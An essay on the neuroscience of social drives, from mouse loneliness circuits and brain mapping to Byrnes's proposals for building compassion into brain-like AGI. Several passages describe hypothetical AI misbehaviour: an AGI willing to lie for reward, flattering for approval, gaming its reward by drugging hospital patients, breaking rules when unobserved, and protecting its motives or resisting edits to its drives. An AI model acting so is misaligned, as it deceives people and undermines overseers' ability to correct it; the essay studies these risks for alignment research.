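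### A circuit for social need in mice

One of the most complete descriptions of a social drive in a mammal comes from the Harvard laboratory that found the galanin parenting cells. *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis* (Liu, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) examines why mice seek company after time alone. In the NOMIS Foundation's *Researchers uncover neurological basis for social contact, a basic human need*, Liu compares this drive to hunger and explains that researchers looking for hunger cells should record while an animal lacks food, not while it eats. The team therefore looked for cells that are active while a mouse lacks company.

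Researchers kept adult female mice alone for up to five days, then reunited them for 10 minutes with the sisters they had lived with. Mice that had been alone longer spent more time with their sisters, though the effect stopped growing after day five. An hour together satisfied the need built up over five days. In small tests, the isolated mice were no more anxious or interested in objects than other mice.

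The team then recorded cells in the medial preoptic nucleus, part of the area that contains the parenting cells, using a miniature microscope and a protein that glows when a cell is active. One group, the isolation cells, was active while a mouse was alone, fell silent soon after a companion arrived and became active again when the companion left. The 2023 preprint, *A Hypothalamic Circuit Underlying the Dynamic Control of Social Homeostasis*, reports that these made up 26% of the cells that responded. Another group, the reunion cells, did the opposite.

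Switching on the isolation cells with light made mice that lived in groups seek more contact. They still did so when the light went off before a reunion, and longer stimulation had a larger effect. The mice avoided a chamber where they received this stimulation, which suggests that it felt unpleasant. Silencing the isolation cells made isolated mice seek less contact, as did switching on the reunion cells. Mice preferred the chamber where their reunion cells were switched on.

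Silencing the reunion cells did not make mice seek more company, although it should have if those cells signal that a mouse has had enough. Liu and colleagues suggest that they may have silenced too few of the cells, or that something else can also satisfy the need for company.

About 80% of the reunion cells are inhibitory. Reunion cells connect directly to the isolation cells and send many fibres to the midbrain area that supplies dopamine to the nucleus accumbens, where dopamine rose when mice reunited. The isolation cells produce different effects through different outputs. Stimulating their fibres to the habenula, an area involved in unpleasant states, made mice avoid a place without changing how much they ate or socialised. Stimulating their fibres to an appetite area made mice eat less but did not seem unpleasant. An engineer could therefore copy the unpleasantness of being alone without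 the loss of appetite.

The team compared six inbred strains of mice and found that isolation affected two weakly, three moderately and one, called FVB, strongly. After three days alone, FVB mice had about as many isolation cells as mice of a moderately affected strain, but the cells were more active. This suggests that genes can change the strength of a social drive without changing how many cells produce it. The stimulation experiments make it plausible that the extra activity causes the extra contact, but a comparison of two strains can't establish this.

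### What touch tells a mouse

The circuit apparently detects company mainly through touch. Mice kept behind a perforated divider could hear and smell their sisters, but after three days they were as eager for contact as mice kept completely alone. Blind and sighted mice were equally eager. A drug that dulls touch made reunited mice take longer to be satisfied.

Soft cloth can partly replace a companion for mice. After lonely FVB mice ran 30 times through a tunnel lined with cloth, they sought less contact, while running through a bare tunnel did not reduce it. Running through the cloth tunnel quietened more than 90% of the 15 isolation cells recorded and activated about 35% of the 27 reunion cells. These samples are small, but the results agree with the behaviour. A machine that copied this drive exactly could satisfy part of its need for company with soft cloth.

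Because touch is raw sensory data, the circuit largely avoids the symbol grounding problem. It can work without representing what others feel or what a friend is. It may still have some learned inputs. The reunion cells responded more strongly to a sister than to an unfamiliar female, and a mouse has to learn who its sister is. But the stranger may have touched the mouse less, which could also explain the difference. Liu and colleagues also found that the isolation cells receive signals from 12 brain areas, including parts of the frontal cortex and hippocampus, but they did not test what these signals contain or how the mouse learns them.

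In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes cites this circuit as an example of a drive he sees no use for in aligning AGI, and he says the same about love, play and lust. The best available example of a mapped social drive is therefore one he would not copy. It is also considerably simpler than the drive he wants most.

### From a circuit to a rule

Even this circuit doesn't yet have an exact rule. Suppose that a mouse's need for company runs from 0 to 1. While the mouse is alone, the need rises each hour by 2.5% of the remaining distance to 1, and while it has company, the need falls each minute by 5% of its current value. This invented rule gives a need of about 0.95 after five days alone and 0.04 after an hour together, which matches the two main findings on timing. But a need that rose in a straight line to 0.95 over five days would match them too, even though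 it would be about 0.19 after one day, compared with 0.46 under the first rule.

Researchers could choose between these curves by measuring contact after many different periods of isolation. Finding where the brain stores the need would be harder. The isolation cells might store it, since they become more active over days alone. But if a mouse still seeks contact after stimulation ends, some of the need must outlast the stimulation. Liu and colleagues suggest that cells further along the circuit may add up the activity by releasing oxytocin and other slow-acting molecules, or that connections may change in strength. An engineer could perhaps ignore where the need is stored in ordinary conditions, but a copy that stored it in the wrong place might lose it or count it twice when the machine was interrupted or restarted.

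The experiments also used only adult females. The researchers left out males because isolated males often fight or try to mate when they meet another mouse, which would have made the need for company hard to measure. The rule might therefore need changes to describe male mice, let alone people.

### Catalogues of cells

To look for a similar circuit in people, researchers would first need to recognise its cells. They can sort cells into types by the genes each one is using, and a cell atlas catalogues those types and their locations. Liu and colleagues used an atlas of the mouse preoptic area to match their isolation and reunion cells to types already described. The match isn't perfect. When they recorded only cells with *Mc4r*, one of the isolation cells' marker genes, about two thirds of those that responded behaved like isolation cells. *Mc4r* is also active in cells that control appetite,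 so it can narrow the search for isolation cells but can't identify them on its own.

Atlases of the human brain now exist too. Kimberly Siletti and colleagues (2023) examined more than three million cell nuclei from about 100 places in the brains of three dead donors. They sorted the nuclei into 461 clusters and 3,313 subclusters, and found that neurons in the midbrain and hindbrain were highly diverse. In 2025 John Tadross and colleagues published an atlas of the human hypothalamus covering more than 400,000 cells. They found many of the same neuron types as in mice, with some differences in which receptors the cells have.

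Adam Marblestone, who heads the non-profit Convergent Research, thinks the distribution of cell types supports Byrnes's division of the brain. In an essay for Asterisk, he cites a 2023 *Nature* paper by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. A system with many specific inborn reactions needs many specialised parts, whereas a learning system can be fairly uniform because experience supplies most of its contents.

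The finding fits Byrnes's account well, but these areas also control breathing, body temperature, blood pressure and much else. They would need many kinds of cell even if they produced no social rewards. An atlas is therefore better evidence for complex inborn machinery below the cortex than for any particular social drive there. It also can't show what a cell does. Researchers learned what the isolation cells do by recording their activity and switching them on and off, which they can't do in tissue from a dead donor.

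### Wiring diagrams and their cost

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a brain or brain region and the connections between them. It would supply much of what an atlas lacks. Most researchers make one by cutting the tissue into very thin slices, photographing them with an electron microscope and using software to follow each fibre from slice to slice. The largest complete maps are of insects. In 2024 a consortium published the connectome of a female fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons.

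In September 2026 researchers completed the map of a male fruit fly, including the nerve cord, which does a similar job to the spinal cord. The map has 166,700 neurons and is the first of its kind for an adult male of any animal, according to WebWire's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map is*, describe the work as a collaboration between the research institute HHMI Janelia, Google and others. Male and female flies court and fight differently, and researchers can now look for differences in wiring that might explain this. They can also follow a signal from the brain to the nerve cord that controls the legs and wings. Flies have no hypothalamus, so researchers can use the maps to learn how an inborn social circuit might work, but not where the human ones are.

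In mammals, researchers have mapped much smaller pieces of the brain. The best-known map of mouse wiring, published in 2025, covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, roughly one five-hundredth of the brain, with about 200,000 cells and 523 million connections. Visual cortex is part of what Byrnes calls the learning subsystem, so the map contains none of the circuits he wants to copy.

A 2023 report for the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that a connectome of the whole mouse brain would cost billions of dollars and take more than a decade. E11 Bio, a non-profit, aims to cut the cost to about $100 million with cheaper microscopes and molecular labels that help software tell neurons apart. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes gives his impression that a full mouse connectome is possible "within years, not decades". He thinks that, with enough funding,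 a human one could also arrive before AGI.

The human brain is much harder to map than a mouse's because its volume is about 1,200 cubic centimetres, compared with about half a cubic centimetre. At E11 Bio's target price per unit of volume, a human connectome would cost around $240 billion. The human hypothalamus is only about 4 cubic centimetres, so mapping it would cost about $800 million. Adding the brainstem, at roughly 30 cubic centimetres, would bring the total to nearly $7 billion. These rough estimates assume that E11 Bio meets its target and that costs rise in proportion to volume, but they suggest that a map for copying only the drives could be far smaller and cost far less than one for emulating a whole person.

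In the smaller map, though, fibres from the amygdala, striatum and cortex would end at the edge of the sample, so researchers would not know which cells they came from. Those fibres include the predictors that Byrnes thinks connect learned concepts to inborn circuits. A single map would also describe only one person, so it could not show how the strength of a drive varies between people.

### Why wiring doesn't give the rule

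Having an animal's connectome, or wiring diagram, does not guarantee that researchers can simulate its behaviour. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers published its connectome in 1986. For decades afterwards, nobody could use it to build a simulation that reproduced all of the worm's behaviour.

A picture of a connection between neurons doesn't show how strongly it acts, and doesn't always show whether it excites or inhibits. Neurons also influence each other without direct connections, by releasing molecules that spread through the surrounding tissue. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues at Princeton activated neurons in the worm C. elegans one at a time and recorded how the others responded. The responses often differed from what the wiring predicted, partly because of these spreading signals.

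Such signals can change what a whole network does. In a 2025 podcast from The Transmitter, the neuroscientist Ann Kennedy compares them to a context signal that makes the same network behave differently under different conditions. One wiring diagram might therefore describe both a hungry animal and a full one. This ambiguity is especially serious in the hypothalamus, where many cells communicate by releasing oxytocin and similar molecules. Some receptors for these molecules also start chemical reactions inside a neuron that last for hours and can change which genes it uses.

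However, researchers can sometimes learn a rule without understanding the wiring. When a rat suckles her pups, oxytocin cells in her hypothalamus fire together every few minutes, and each burst makes her release milk. Gareth Leng and other researchers spent decades working out how the cells do this. Their 2008 computer model needed signals sent from the branches where neurons usually receive them. An engineer who wanted only the rule could have written "release a pulse every few minutes during suckling" long before anyone understood the mechanism.

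Copying a drive has an advantage over emulating a brain from its parts, because it only requires knowing when the oxytocin pulses come and what they do. An emulation must model the oxytocin cells in enough detail for the pulses to appear. With oxytocin, however, researchers could observe the pulses' effect directly in the release of milk. The output of a compassion circuit would be a brief change in how good or bad a thought feels, which they have no equally direct way to measure. They would have to find the circuit's cells before they could be confident about its rule.

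### The gap between mice and people

Researchers found the mouse circuit using genetic engineering, viruses and optical fibres in the brain, and they can't use most of these methods on healthy people. Surgeons occasionally place electrodes in or near the human hypothalamus, for example to treat severe cluster headaches, but few patients have this surgery. In a 2018 interview with the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, the mouse researcher Cornelius Gross said that nobody in the human literature talks about the hypothalamus and behaviour. He said this was partly because brain scanners can't easily image such a small structure.

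The scans of approval and charitable giving were too coarse to separate small groups of cells. Stronger scanners can resolve about a millimetre, but even a cubic millimetre of brain contains thousands of neurons. If the neurons for "friend" and "enemy" are neighbours that inhibit each other, as Byrnes suspects, a scan would show the same spot active for both.

Nobody has tested the cell groups that Byrnes proposes for compassion and spite, and his guesses about their location leave a large area to search. If the conspecific signal isn't in the medial preoptic area, he would look elsewhere in the medial hypothalamus, then in the lateral hypothalamus, and then in the rest of the steering subsystem. He also warns that the signal for how pleased another person seems might not have a single group of cells to itself. It might use two groups, one for pleasure and one for displeasure, or exist only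 as a step in a calculation spread over other cells. So an experimenter who failed to find a single group couldn't conclude that his account was wrong.

The table compares what researchers know about social need in mice with what they know about compassion and spite in people.

| Part of the description | Social need in mice | Compassion and spite in people |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | Two groups with known marker genes | Guesses about the general area |
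| Inputs and outputs | Touch and several outputs identified | Proposed but untested |
| Rule | Direction of the effects known, exact rule unknown | A sketch that Byrnes expects to be too simple |
| Training of learned inputs | Unknown | An error signal that nobody has measured |
| Variation in strength | Differences between inbred strains | Personality and twin studies, not linked to a circuit |

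Compassion also depends on reading other people's feelings, so engineers may need a description of human emotions as well as of one circuit. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes says a detailed and complete model of human emotions and moods would help with every method he has considered. He says no such model exists and he doesn't know how to get one soon. He thinks a complete human connectome might be enough if researchers also did a lot of work to interpret it. With less data, they would need to do even more. The worm suggests that he is right about how much interpretation is needed, and perhaps that a connectome alone would not be enough. Researchers would probably also need recordings, at least from animals with similar circuits.

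### Personality as evidence

Byrnes plans to look for evidence in the large body of research on human personality instead of waiting for these maps. He believes people's personalities differ largely because their innate drives and reflexes have different strengths. If so, personality tests already provide very indirect evidence about the circuits.

Byrnes also has a practical reason for wanting to know how inborn settings lead to adult character. His argument for copying human drives starts from the possibility that humans can bring about a good future. Some people help with this and others make things worse, so designers would want a machine like the people who help, who might, for instance, care more about the truth than about telling others what they want to hear. To build one, they would need to know how the settings produce such a character. Byrnes compares the genes behind these settings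 to a machine's source code and the adult's motives to the model that results from training.

The illustrative formula for compassion and spite shows how this might work. With an arousal of 0.5, a friend's suffering produced a reward of −0.24 and an enemy's suffering produced +0.24. Someone with half the arousal would get −0.12 and +0.12, so they would be less compassionate and less spiteful. Someone with normal arousal but a friend setting of 0.4, half the usual value, would also get −0.12 from a friend's suffering, but still +0.24 from an enemy's. A researcher could not distinguish these two people by testing compassion alone, but could tell which setting differed by testing spite as well.

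In real people, experience would blur this pattern. Someone may score low on compassion because of weak arousal, a harsh childhood or a job that requires them to ignore distress. Twin studies can separate genetic influences from some of these causes, but they can't identify which circuit a gene affects. One gene can also change many traits at once. In the podcast from The Transmitter, Kennedy discusses a woman with a mutation who feels no pain and reports never having felt angry or afraid. Kennedy speculates that the woman's hypothalamus may be less able to sustain the activity behind lasting emotional states. If Kennedy is right, a researcher who assumed that each emotion has its own adjustable strength would mistake one change for several weak drives.

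A reader of Byrnes's post warned that the project might find nothing, because there is little research linking personality to genes or brain circuits. Human data could still help rule out proposed circuits. For example, if compassion and spite varied independently after researchers accounted for upbringing, low arousal could not be the main reason some people feel little compassion. Researchers could also measure a social behaviour in several mouse strains, record the cells behind it and check whether the strength of their activity predicts the behaviour. They could then look for the same pattern of traits in people whose genes differ in similar ways.

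### The case for mapping the reward circuits

Marblestone thinks the maps are worth funding because AI researchers have neglected what the steering subsystem does. He divides a learning system into its architecture, its learning rule and its training signals. In his view, AI researchers have largely mastered the first two but have explored only a small part of what training signals can do. He has argued since 2016 that evolution gave the brain many specific training signals, and he thinks Byrnes has explained how they could teach an animal complicated social behaviour.

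Byrnes's best evidence that the brain computes elaborate rewards comes from songbirds. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine cells respond to whether a note came closer to the remembered song. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same system suppresses these responses. The reward therefore depends on both a memory and who is listening. Compassion, as Byrnes describes it, would also need a reward based on learned information and social context. The songbird evidence shows that a brain can compute such a reward, but not that the human brain computes one for other people's feelings.

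Fruit flies provide evidence that one brain can use many training signals. According to Asterisk, the fly brain has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of its centre for learned associations. Marblestone suggests that this arrangement is very old and could support many separate predictors. Byrnes thinks the human brain has many predictors, perhaps hundreds or thousands. If that is right, researchers who found the compassion circuit would still have to work out which predictors it trains and which it takes input from.

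Marblestone says that testing Byrnes's ideas without a more unified map of the brain would be "something of a fishing expedition". He wants large mapping projects and new research groups, and expects useful results to take more than a few years even then. He accepts that the work would contribute little to AI safety if developers reach general intelligence with large language models, which work very differently from the brain. His organisation helps to build mapping technology, so he has a stake in the conclusion, but the songbird and fly results don't depend on him.

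Marblestone also co-wrote *NeuroAI for AI Safety* with 14 others. The paper proposes using other methods alongside maps to infer the brain's reward functions. These include training artificial networks on various tasks to see which ones come to resemble the brain, inverse reinforcement learning, and comparing related species. The paper argues that no single level of description is likely to be enough. A detailed simulation of the whole brain is probably many years away and would use computing power very inefficiently, while a description of goals alone might omit details that make people safe. The paper also acknowledges that many of the ideas it reviews are at a very early stage and have appeared mainly in blog posts, white papers and short talks.

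Inferring rewards from behaviour would take much less work than mapping a human hypothalamus, but different rewards can produce the same behaviour, as they can in the ultimatum game. Similarly, the lonely mice might have sought contact because company is pleasant or because being alone is unpleasant, and watching them could not have shown which. Liu and colleagues found separate cells for each by switching the cells on and seeing which chamber the mice chose. The difference could matter a great deal in a machine, because one driven only to end an unpleasant feeling would have no reason to seek company if its designers, or the machine itself, turned the feeling off.

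## Building the drives into an artificial learner

Even if researchers had mapped the circuit for compassion and knew its exact rule, engineers would still have to make it work in a machine that had learned its own way of representing the world. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes imagines that a team with a working brain-like AGI asks him how to do this. The AGI is currently clever, indifferent to people and willing to lie for reward. The team can write any reward function it likes into the source code.

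A programmer can easily write a reward function for raising a company's bank balance by comparing today's balance with yesterday's. Sympathy Reward is harder to write because it depends on whether Ann is in pain, which no instrument can measure. The machine's learned network may accurately represent whether she is in pain, but it does so in unlabelled numbers, so the engineers face the symbol grounding problem too.

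Byrnes divides the task of building these drives into three steps. The machine must have concepts of human feelings that the reward function can read, it must use those concepts when it attends to people, and the resulting thoughts must trigger reward.

### Making feelings readable

Byrnes suspects that it doesn't make sense for programmers to write the concepts in directly, as many evolutionary psychologists believe the genome does. Listing the feelings is easy, but a concept of grief is useful only because of its connections to other things, such as a flat voice, an empty chair at dinner or a text message that says "I'm fine". There are too many connections to write down, so the machine has to learn them, and the programmers then don't know where in the machine they are.

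Designers could instead build feelings such as pain and arousal into the machine, which would form concepts of those states as it learned to predict them. A short-term predictor could then learn from the machine's own states and recognize other people's states, as Byrnes thinks happens in the brain. Nobody would have to label the training data by hand, because the code that causes a state can also record when it occurs.

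However, a concept learned from the machine's own distress applies to people only if similar things distress both. A machine whose only distress came from running short of memory would recognise little of what a man feels when his wife leaves him. Designers would therefore have to copy much of human emotional life, which nobody has fully modelled. They would also have to decide whether to build something that might really suffer.

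The remaining option is to let the machine form its own concepts and label them afterwards. A machine that watched a lot of YouTube would need concepts of people's feelings to predict what people do next. Programmers would search its network for the activity that represents sadness or relief and connect that activity to the reward function. The machine would not have to feel anything itself. Byrnes leans towards this option. However, he wonders whether it would undermine his plan for teaching honesty, because a machine may need humanlike emotions before its love of clarity can turn into pride.

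Researchers already search language models this way. These models differ greatly from the brain, but they also learn their concepts from data. Researchers look for a "direction", a pattern across many artificial neurons that grows stronger when a concept applies. *Sparse autoencoder emotion analysis in Gemma 3 1B*, a forum write-up on one very small model, reports a few separate emotion directions that the experimenter could turn up or down.

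Establishing what a direction represents is harder. In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain like model based RL AGI* (2023), Byrnes asked how programmers would know that a pattern of activity represents human flourishing, rather than a person saying the words "human flourishing" in a video.

*The Pain Axis* (2026) illustrates how a reasonable label could mislead. It describes a "pain" direction in language models on which harm to the model scores 1.03 higher than a user's suffering. Four sets of word embeddings, which capture only how words are used, gave differences between −0.44 and +0.30, so the wording of the scenarios doesn't explain the gap. The score fell in at least 22 of 25 models when users aimed insults and harsh criticism at themselves instead of the model.

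If an engineer had named this direction "pain" and connected it to Sympathy Reward, that reward would have responded mainly to attacks on the machine itself. Tests like these can catch the mistake, but only if someone thinks to include the right comparison.

### Directing attention to people

Even if software can read the machine's concept of sadness, that concept has no effect while the machine is thinking about solar cells. The only plausible way Byrnes can think of to make the machine apply it to people is to imitate the brain. Software would detect a face or voice, draw the machine's attention to the person and read the machine's concepts of feelings at that moment. Ordinary machine learning can already supply the detectors. Byrnes would also make paying attention to people somewhat rewarding, since a machine with sympathy alone could avoid displeasure by thinking about something else.

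Engineers would have to decide what the detectors respond to. The detectors in humans seem to respond to appealing animals as well as people, but Byrnes is inclined to tune the machine's detectors to people only. The machine would then treat animals well to the extent that people wanted it to. He says people mostly do want this when it requires no sacrifice from them. This would do little for animals whose good treatment is expensive, such as those on farms.

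Training on video adds a complication, because a learner may react differently to a face on a screen than to a person in the room. Byrnes speculates that realistic images seemed alive to adults in the ancient Near East until a gradual change between roughly 1300 and 800 BC. In Mesopotamia, for example, worshippers fed and dressed statues and took them to visit other statues. If he is right, a culture can largely suppress people's social reactions to images. A machine trained on recordings might similarly come to see the people in them as mere pictures, and designers would need to check that it still had sympathy for real people.

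### Rewards from watching and from conversation

A machine could acquire sympathy from recordings, because a viewer can see that a stranger is in pain. Recordings could not give it a desire for approval, because nobody in them is thinking about the machine, so Byrnes would also have it talk to live people. For example, someone brings it a problem, it finds a solution, and the person says "great!" The machine recognises that the person is pleased with it, and the reward function turns this recognition into Approval Reward.

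Designers could choose whose approval counts by using software that recognises those people on video. But they would have much less control over how the machine won that approval, and Byrnes expects it to learn to seem honest more easily than to be honest. He would still include real people, partly because the machine is supposed to share its insights with them. He also thinks wanting their approval has good effects, such as respect for democratic fairness, as well as bad ones, such as flattery.

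Each reward also needs a strength. Byrnes reasons that an extremely weak Sympathy Reward would do nothing and an extremely strong one would overwhelm every other motive, so there should be a useful range in between. He admits that the argument isn't conclusive and that he doesn't know where the range is. Suppose sympathy becomes useful at a setting of 3 and starts to override people's wishes at 7. Any setting in between would work. But if it started to override their wishes at 2, no setting would be both useful and safe. The range could also move as the machine gained new abilities, since a machine that can drug people without their noticing has more ways to make them happy against their will.

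### Suffering the machine can't see

Ann may also fall ill in another city, beyond the range of any detector, and the machine should still care when it reads about her illness. Any learner will carry over some of its reaction from seeing Ann's pain to reading about it, because the two are similar. Byrnes argues in *Social drives 1* that this similarity is enough only if the reward signal itself generalises.

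He gives the example of a spider. The genome can build a circuit that punishes an animal when a big spider is in view, but it can't build one that directly detects a spider behind the sofa. If the animal generalises only when it learns from its rewards, it will fear the hidden spider at first. But the circuit doesn't punish it while the spider is out of sight, so it learns that hidden spiders are fine. When it sees a spider, it could then make itself feel better by closing its eyes.

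A machine's concern for Ann could fade, just as a child who sees a friend's chocolate but tastes none stops enjoying the sight. Suppose that seeing Ann in pain gives the machine a reward of −1, and that it expects −0.6 when it first reads about her illness. If the reward function responds only to what the detectors pick up, the actual reward from reading is 0, and the expectation shrinks towards 0.

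To prevent this, Byrnes makes the generalisation happen before the reward is calculated, by feeding a short-term predictor's output into the reward function even when Ann is absent. Reading about her illness then produces an actual reward of −0.6. The machine's expectation was correct, so it has no error to unlearn. It also can't avoid this negative reward by switching off its camera.

Most reward functions in AI score only events in the world, but this one also responds to what the machine is thinking. People get rewards from their thoughts too, for example when they realise that a puzzling remark made an hour earlier was a compliment.

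In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes argues that rewards of this kind help restrain people when nobody is watching. He imagines an all-powerful being offering to buy his spouse a bubble tea if he presses a button that destroys a distant planet of peaceful aliens. Nobody would ever know, but he would refuse because the thought of the aliens' fate is unpleasant. A machine that loses reward only when caught has no such deterrent, and each time it benefits from breaking a rule undetected, it learns that breaking rules brings reward.

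Rewarding thoughts doesn't guarantee good behaviour, since curiosity also rewards thoughts and Byrnes expects it to make a machine less safe. A reader of the essay questioned how far inborn compassion extends even in people, pointing out that for most of history almost nobody objected to slavery, even though many people lived beside slaves. The reader thinks people learn much of their concern for others from culture and reasoning, which gradually change what feels bad to them.

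Byrnes's mechanism can accommodate this, because the predictor will respond to distant strangers only if the learner has come to think of them as beings who suffer. But if the objection is right, engineers could install the predictor correctly and still not know whose suffering would affect the learner.

### Whether the labels should keep changing

The predictor learns from labelled cases, and engineers have to decide when, if ever, it should stop learning. Byrnes calls this the "visceral reaction updating dilemma" because the labels shape the machine's gut reactions rather than its factual beliefs.

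A machine that helps run a hospital ward might have a detector that labels patients as suffering when they grimace or groan. A predictor would learn to give the same label from everything the machine knows about a patient. This would work well until the hospital introduced a drug that relaxes the face and throat but doesn't relieve pain.

Suppose the predictor is still learning. Because the machine understands the drug, the predictor at first rates these patients' suffering at 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The detector registers a calm, quiet patient and outputs 0. If the predictor corrects a tenth of its remaining error with each patient, its rating falls to about 0.1 after 20 patients. The machine still believes that the patients are in pain, but the belief now causes it almost no displeasure. Giving the drug has also become an easy way to avoid the displeasure of sympathy, so the machine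 has a motive to give it to everyone. This is specification gaming, in which a system scores well on its reward function in a way its designers never intended.

Now suppose the engineers stopped the predictor's learning before the drug arrived. The rating stays at 0.8, and the machine continues to care about these patients. But the rest of the machine must keep learning medicine to be useful. When the predictor stopped learning, its input was activity that represented a rough idea of being hurt. As the machine learns more, it divides that idea into several precise ones, and the same activity may come to represent damaged tissue. The predictor would then report great suffering in an unconscious patient during surgery and none in an amputee who feels pain in the missing leg, so the machine would object to the operation and ignore the amputee.

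| Patient | Suffering? | Reading if learning continues | Reading if learning stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groaning with a broken leg | Yes | Suffering | Suffering |
| Wounded, with face and throat relaxed by the drug | Yes | Not suffering | Suffering |
| Unconscious during surgery | No | Not suffering | Suffering |
| Groaning with pain in a missing leg | Yes | Suffering | Not suffering |

A compromise would stop the learning only in certain situations. Byrnes thinks the brain does something similar, and that its predictor for other people learns only when somebody is physically present. On the ward, engineers could stop the predictor learning from anyone who had taken the drug. But they would have to know about the drug in advance, and a very capable machine might invent its own. Pausing the learning can also preserve a mistake. Someone terrified of spiders may meet thousands of harmless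 ones without becoming calmer, because the fear triggers the bodily reaction it predicts.

The machine might also protect its own motives. Byrnes has never smoked, because he doesn't want to become someone who craves cigarettes. Similarly, a machine that cared about its patients could foresee what the drug would do to its concern for them, and avoid it. A reader of *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* favours building in this kind of foresight, so that a machine can reject a change to itself because it would lead to torture. This helps only if the machine already has good motives when it becomes able to protect them, since it could protect bad ones just as well.

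Byrnes says he kept rejecting plans because of one side of the dilemma and then rejecting the alternatives because of the other. He now leans towards letting the machine keep learning, because people do, and relying on its foresight to preserve its important values. He would also have the machine begin by studying the risks of AI and advising people, which would postpone some of the disruption from new technology. But he warns that careful thought about philosophy may be enough to change a machine's concepts drastically.

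Researchers disagree about how quickly a fixed label would go wrong. The reader who raised slavery also noted that models such as Claude Opus can already reason in detail about fairly unfamiliar moral cases, using intuitions from training. Byrnes's essay anticipates a similar point and argues that such cases are not really new to a language model, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. But he thinks the future could be as unfamiliar to a machine as today's world would be to an ancient Egyptian.

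The dilemma also affects how engineers should make feelings readable. If the machine has its own feelings, they can keep providing fresh labels. Programmers who attach the labels themselves must search the network again whenever its concepts change, and they risk choosing the wrong activity each time. Byrnes acknowledges this problem with the labelling approach he prefers.

### Leaving out spite

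Engineers could also edit a drive as they install it. In the illustrative formula for compassion and spite, someone's suffering becomes rewarding when the friend setting is negative. Byrnes suggests keeping the setting always positive, which would be very easy in code. The machine would then never get Schadenfreude Reward or Provocation Reward. He isn't worried that the machine would fail to stand up to bullies. Sympathy for the victim would give it a reason to stop them, and it could plan how to do so without wanting the bullies to suffer.

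This change would also affect whose approval rewards the machine. People usually don't enjoy pleasing someone they regard as an enemy. With the setting fixed at positive, a bully's praise would reward the machine as much as anyone else's, unless its designers excluded the bully in some other way.

Byrnes is more concerned that leaving out an emotion could make a machine worse at recognizing it in others. On his account, people recognize someone else's stress using a concept they learned from their own. He thinks it possible that a machine that had never felt spite would misread someone who was gloating.

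The damage would depend on how much information the reward function needs about the other person's feeling. The formula uses only how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling is, and a machine that had felt other pleasures could probably tell that gloating is pleasant. It might not be able to tell a gloating man from a cheerful one. It could still learn the difference by watching how such people behave, but the reward function would have no label for it.

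Byrnes mentions several ways round the problem. Designers could include spite at a very low level, include it only during part of the training, or use a method that doesn't require the machine to feel spite, such as finding and labelling its concept of spite. If they removed spite after training, though, the machine would have no new experiences of its own to keep the concept accurate. A small permanent amount would avoid this but leave some of the motive they wanted to remove.

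Another reader doubted that friendship and hostility can be separated, and expected a more capable system to resist the attempt. If the friend setting is a number in the code, it can't become negative unless someone, possibly the machine, rewrites the code. But even without spite, the machine could still treat people as opponents if they got in its way.

### Agents that share a partner's hunger

Nobody can yet try these steps on a brain-like AGI, but researchers have tried simpler forms of artificial empathy, and others have given agents a dislike of inequality. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, trained agents to keep their own energy close to a target. Their simplest task imitates an experiment in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent could either eat food or pass it to a partner with no other supply.

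The researchers compared four versions of this agent. One had no information about its partner, and another could observe the partner's energy. In a third, the partner's need was part of the agent's own drive, and the fourth combined this coupling with observation. An agent earned reward by reducing its drive, and for the coupled agents the drive was:

drive = own need + 0.5 × partner's need

In a second task, need was the square of the distance between an agent's energy and the target of 0. A piece of food added 0.1 to an agent's energy. The program multiplied any reduction in drive by 100 to get the reward. Suppose the agent's energy is −0.2 and its partner's is −0.6. Eating lowers the agent's own need from 0.04 to 0.01, for a reward of 3. Passing the food lowers the partner's need from 0.36 to 0.25, and half of that reduction counts toward the agent's reward, which is 5.5, so the agent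 does better by passing. If both had an energy of −0.2, passing would bring a reward of only 1.5 and the agent would do better by eating.

Agents without the coupling let their partners go hungry, even when they could see the partner's energy. Coupled agents kept themselves and their partners alive much longer. In the simplest task, coupled agents that could not see the partner's energy passed food very often, while those that could see it were more likely to pass food when the partner was low on energy. In another task, where both agents could move around a field, one coupled agent fetched food for a partner too low on energy to move. Both agents in that task used the same trained network, so each was helping essentially a copy of itself.

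The main result is almost inevitable. In the simplest task, passing food never improves the agent's own energy, so an agent without the coupling has no reason to pass it. Still, the experiment clearly illustrates that an agent can know about another's need without caring about it.

A further experiment is more relevant to installing drives in a machine because the agent could no longer observe its partner's energy directly. Instead, a fixed rule, the same for both agents, turned each agent's energy into an outward "expression" of five numbers. The agent learned to infer its own energy from its own expression, then applied what it had learned to its partner's expression. This is a small-scale version of giving a machine its own feelings so that it can read other people's.

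In a task where the agent had to carry food across five positions, pairs survived for about 2,100 steps on average with the coupling alone and about 2,800 with both the coupling and the decoded information about the partner. With only the information, they survived for about 350 steps, barely longer than the 333 steps it takes for energy to fall from its target level to zero without eating.

The researchers also tried an untrained decoder with random settings. Unexpectedly, coupled pairs still survived for about 1,100 to 1,600 steps on average, so long survival is weak evidence that an agent reads its partner correctly. The trained decoder also benefited from both agents expressing their needs by the same rule, which wouldn't be true of a machine and a person.

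These experiments test a reward term rather than a human drive. Yoshida and Man included the partner's need directly in the reward calculation and chose its weight of 0.5. The agents didn't have to recognise another person, distinguish friends from enemies or avoid unlearning their concern.

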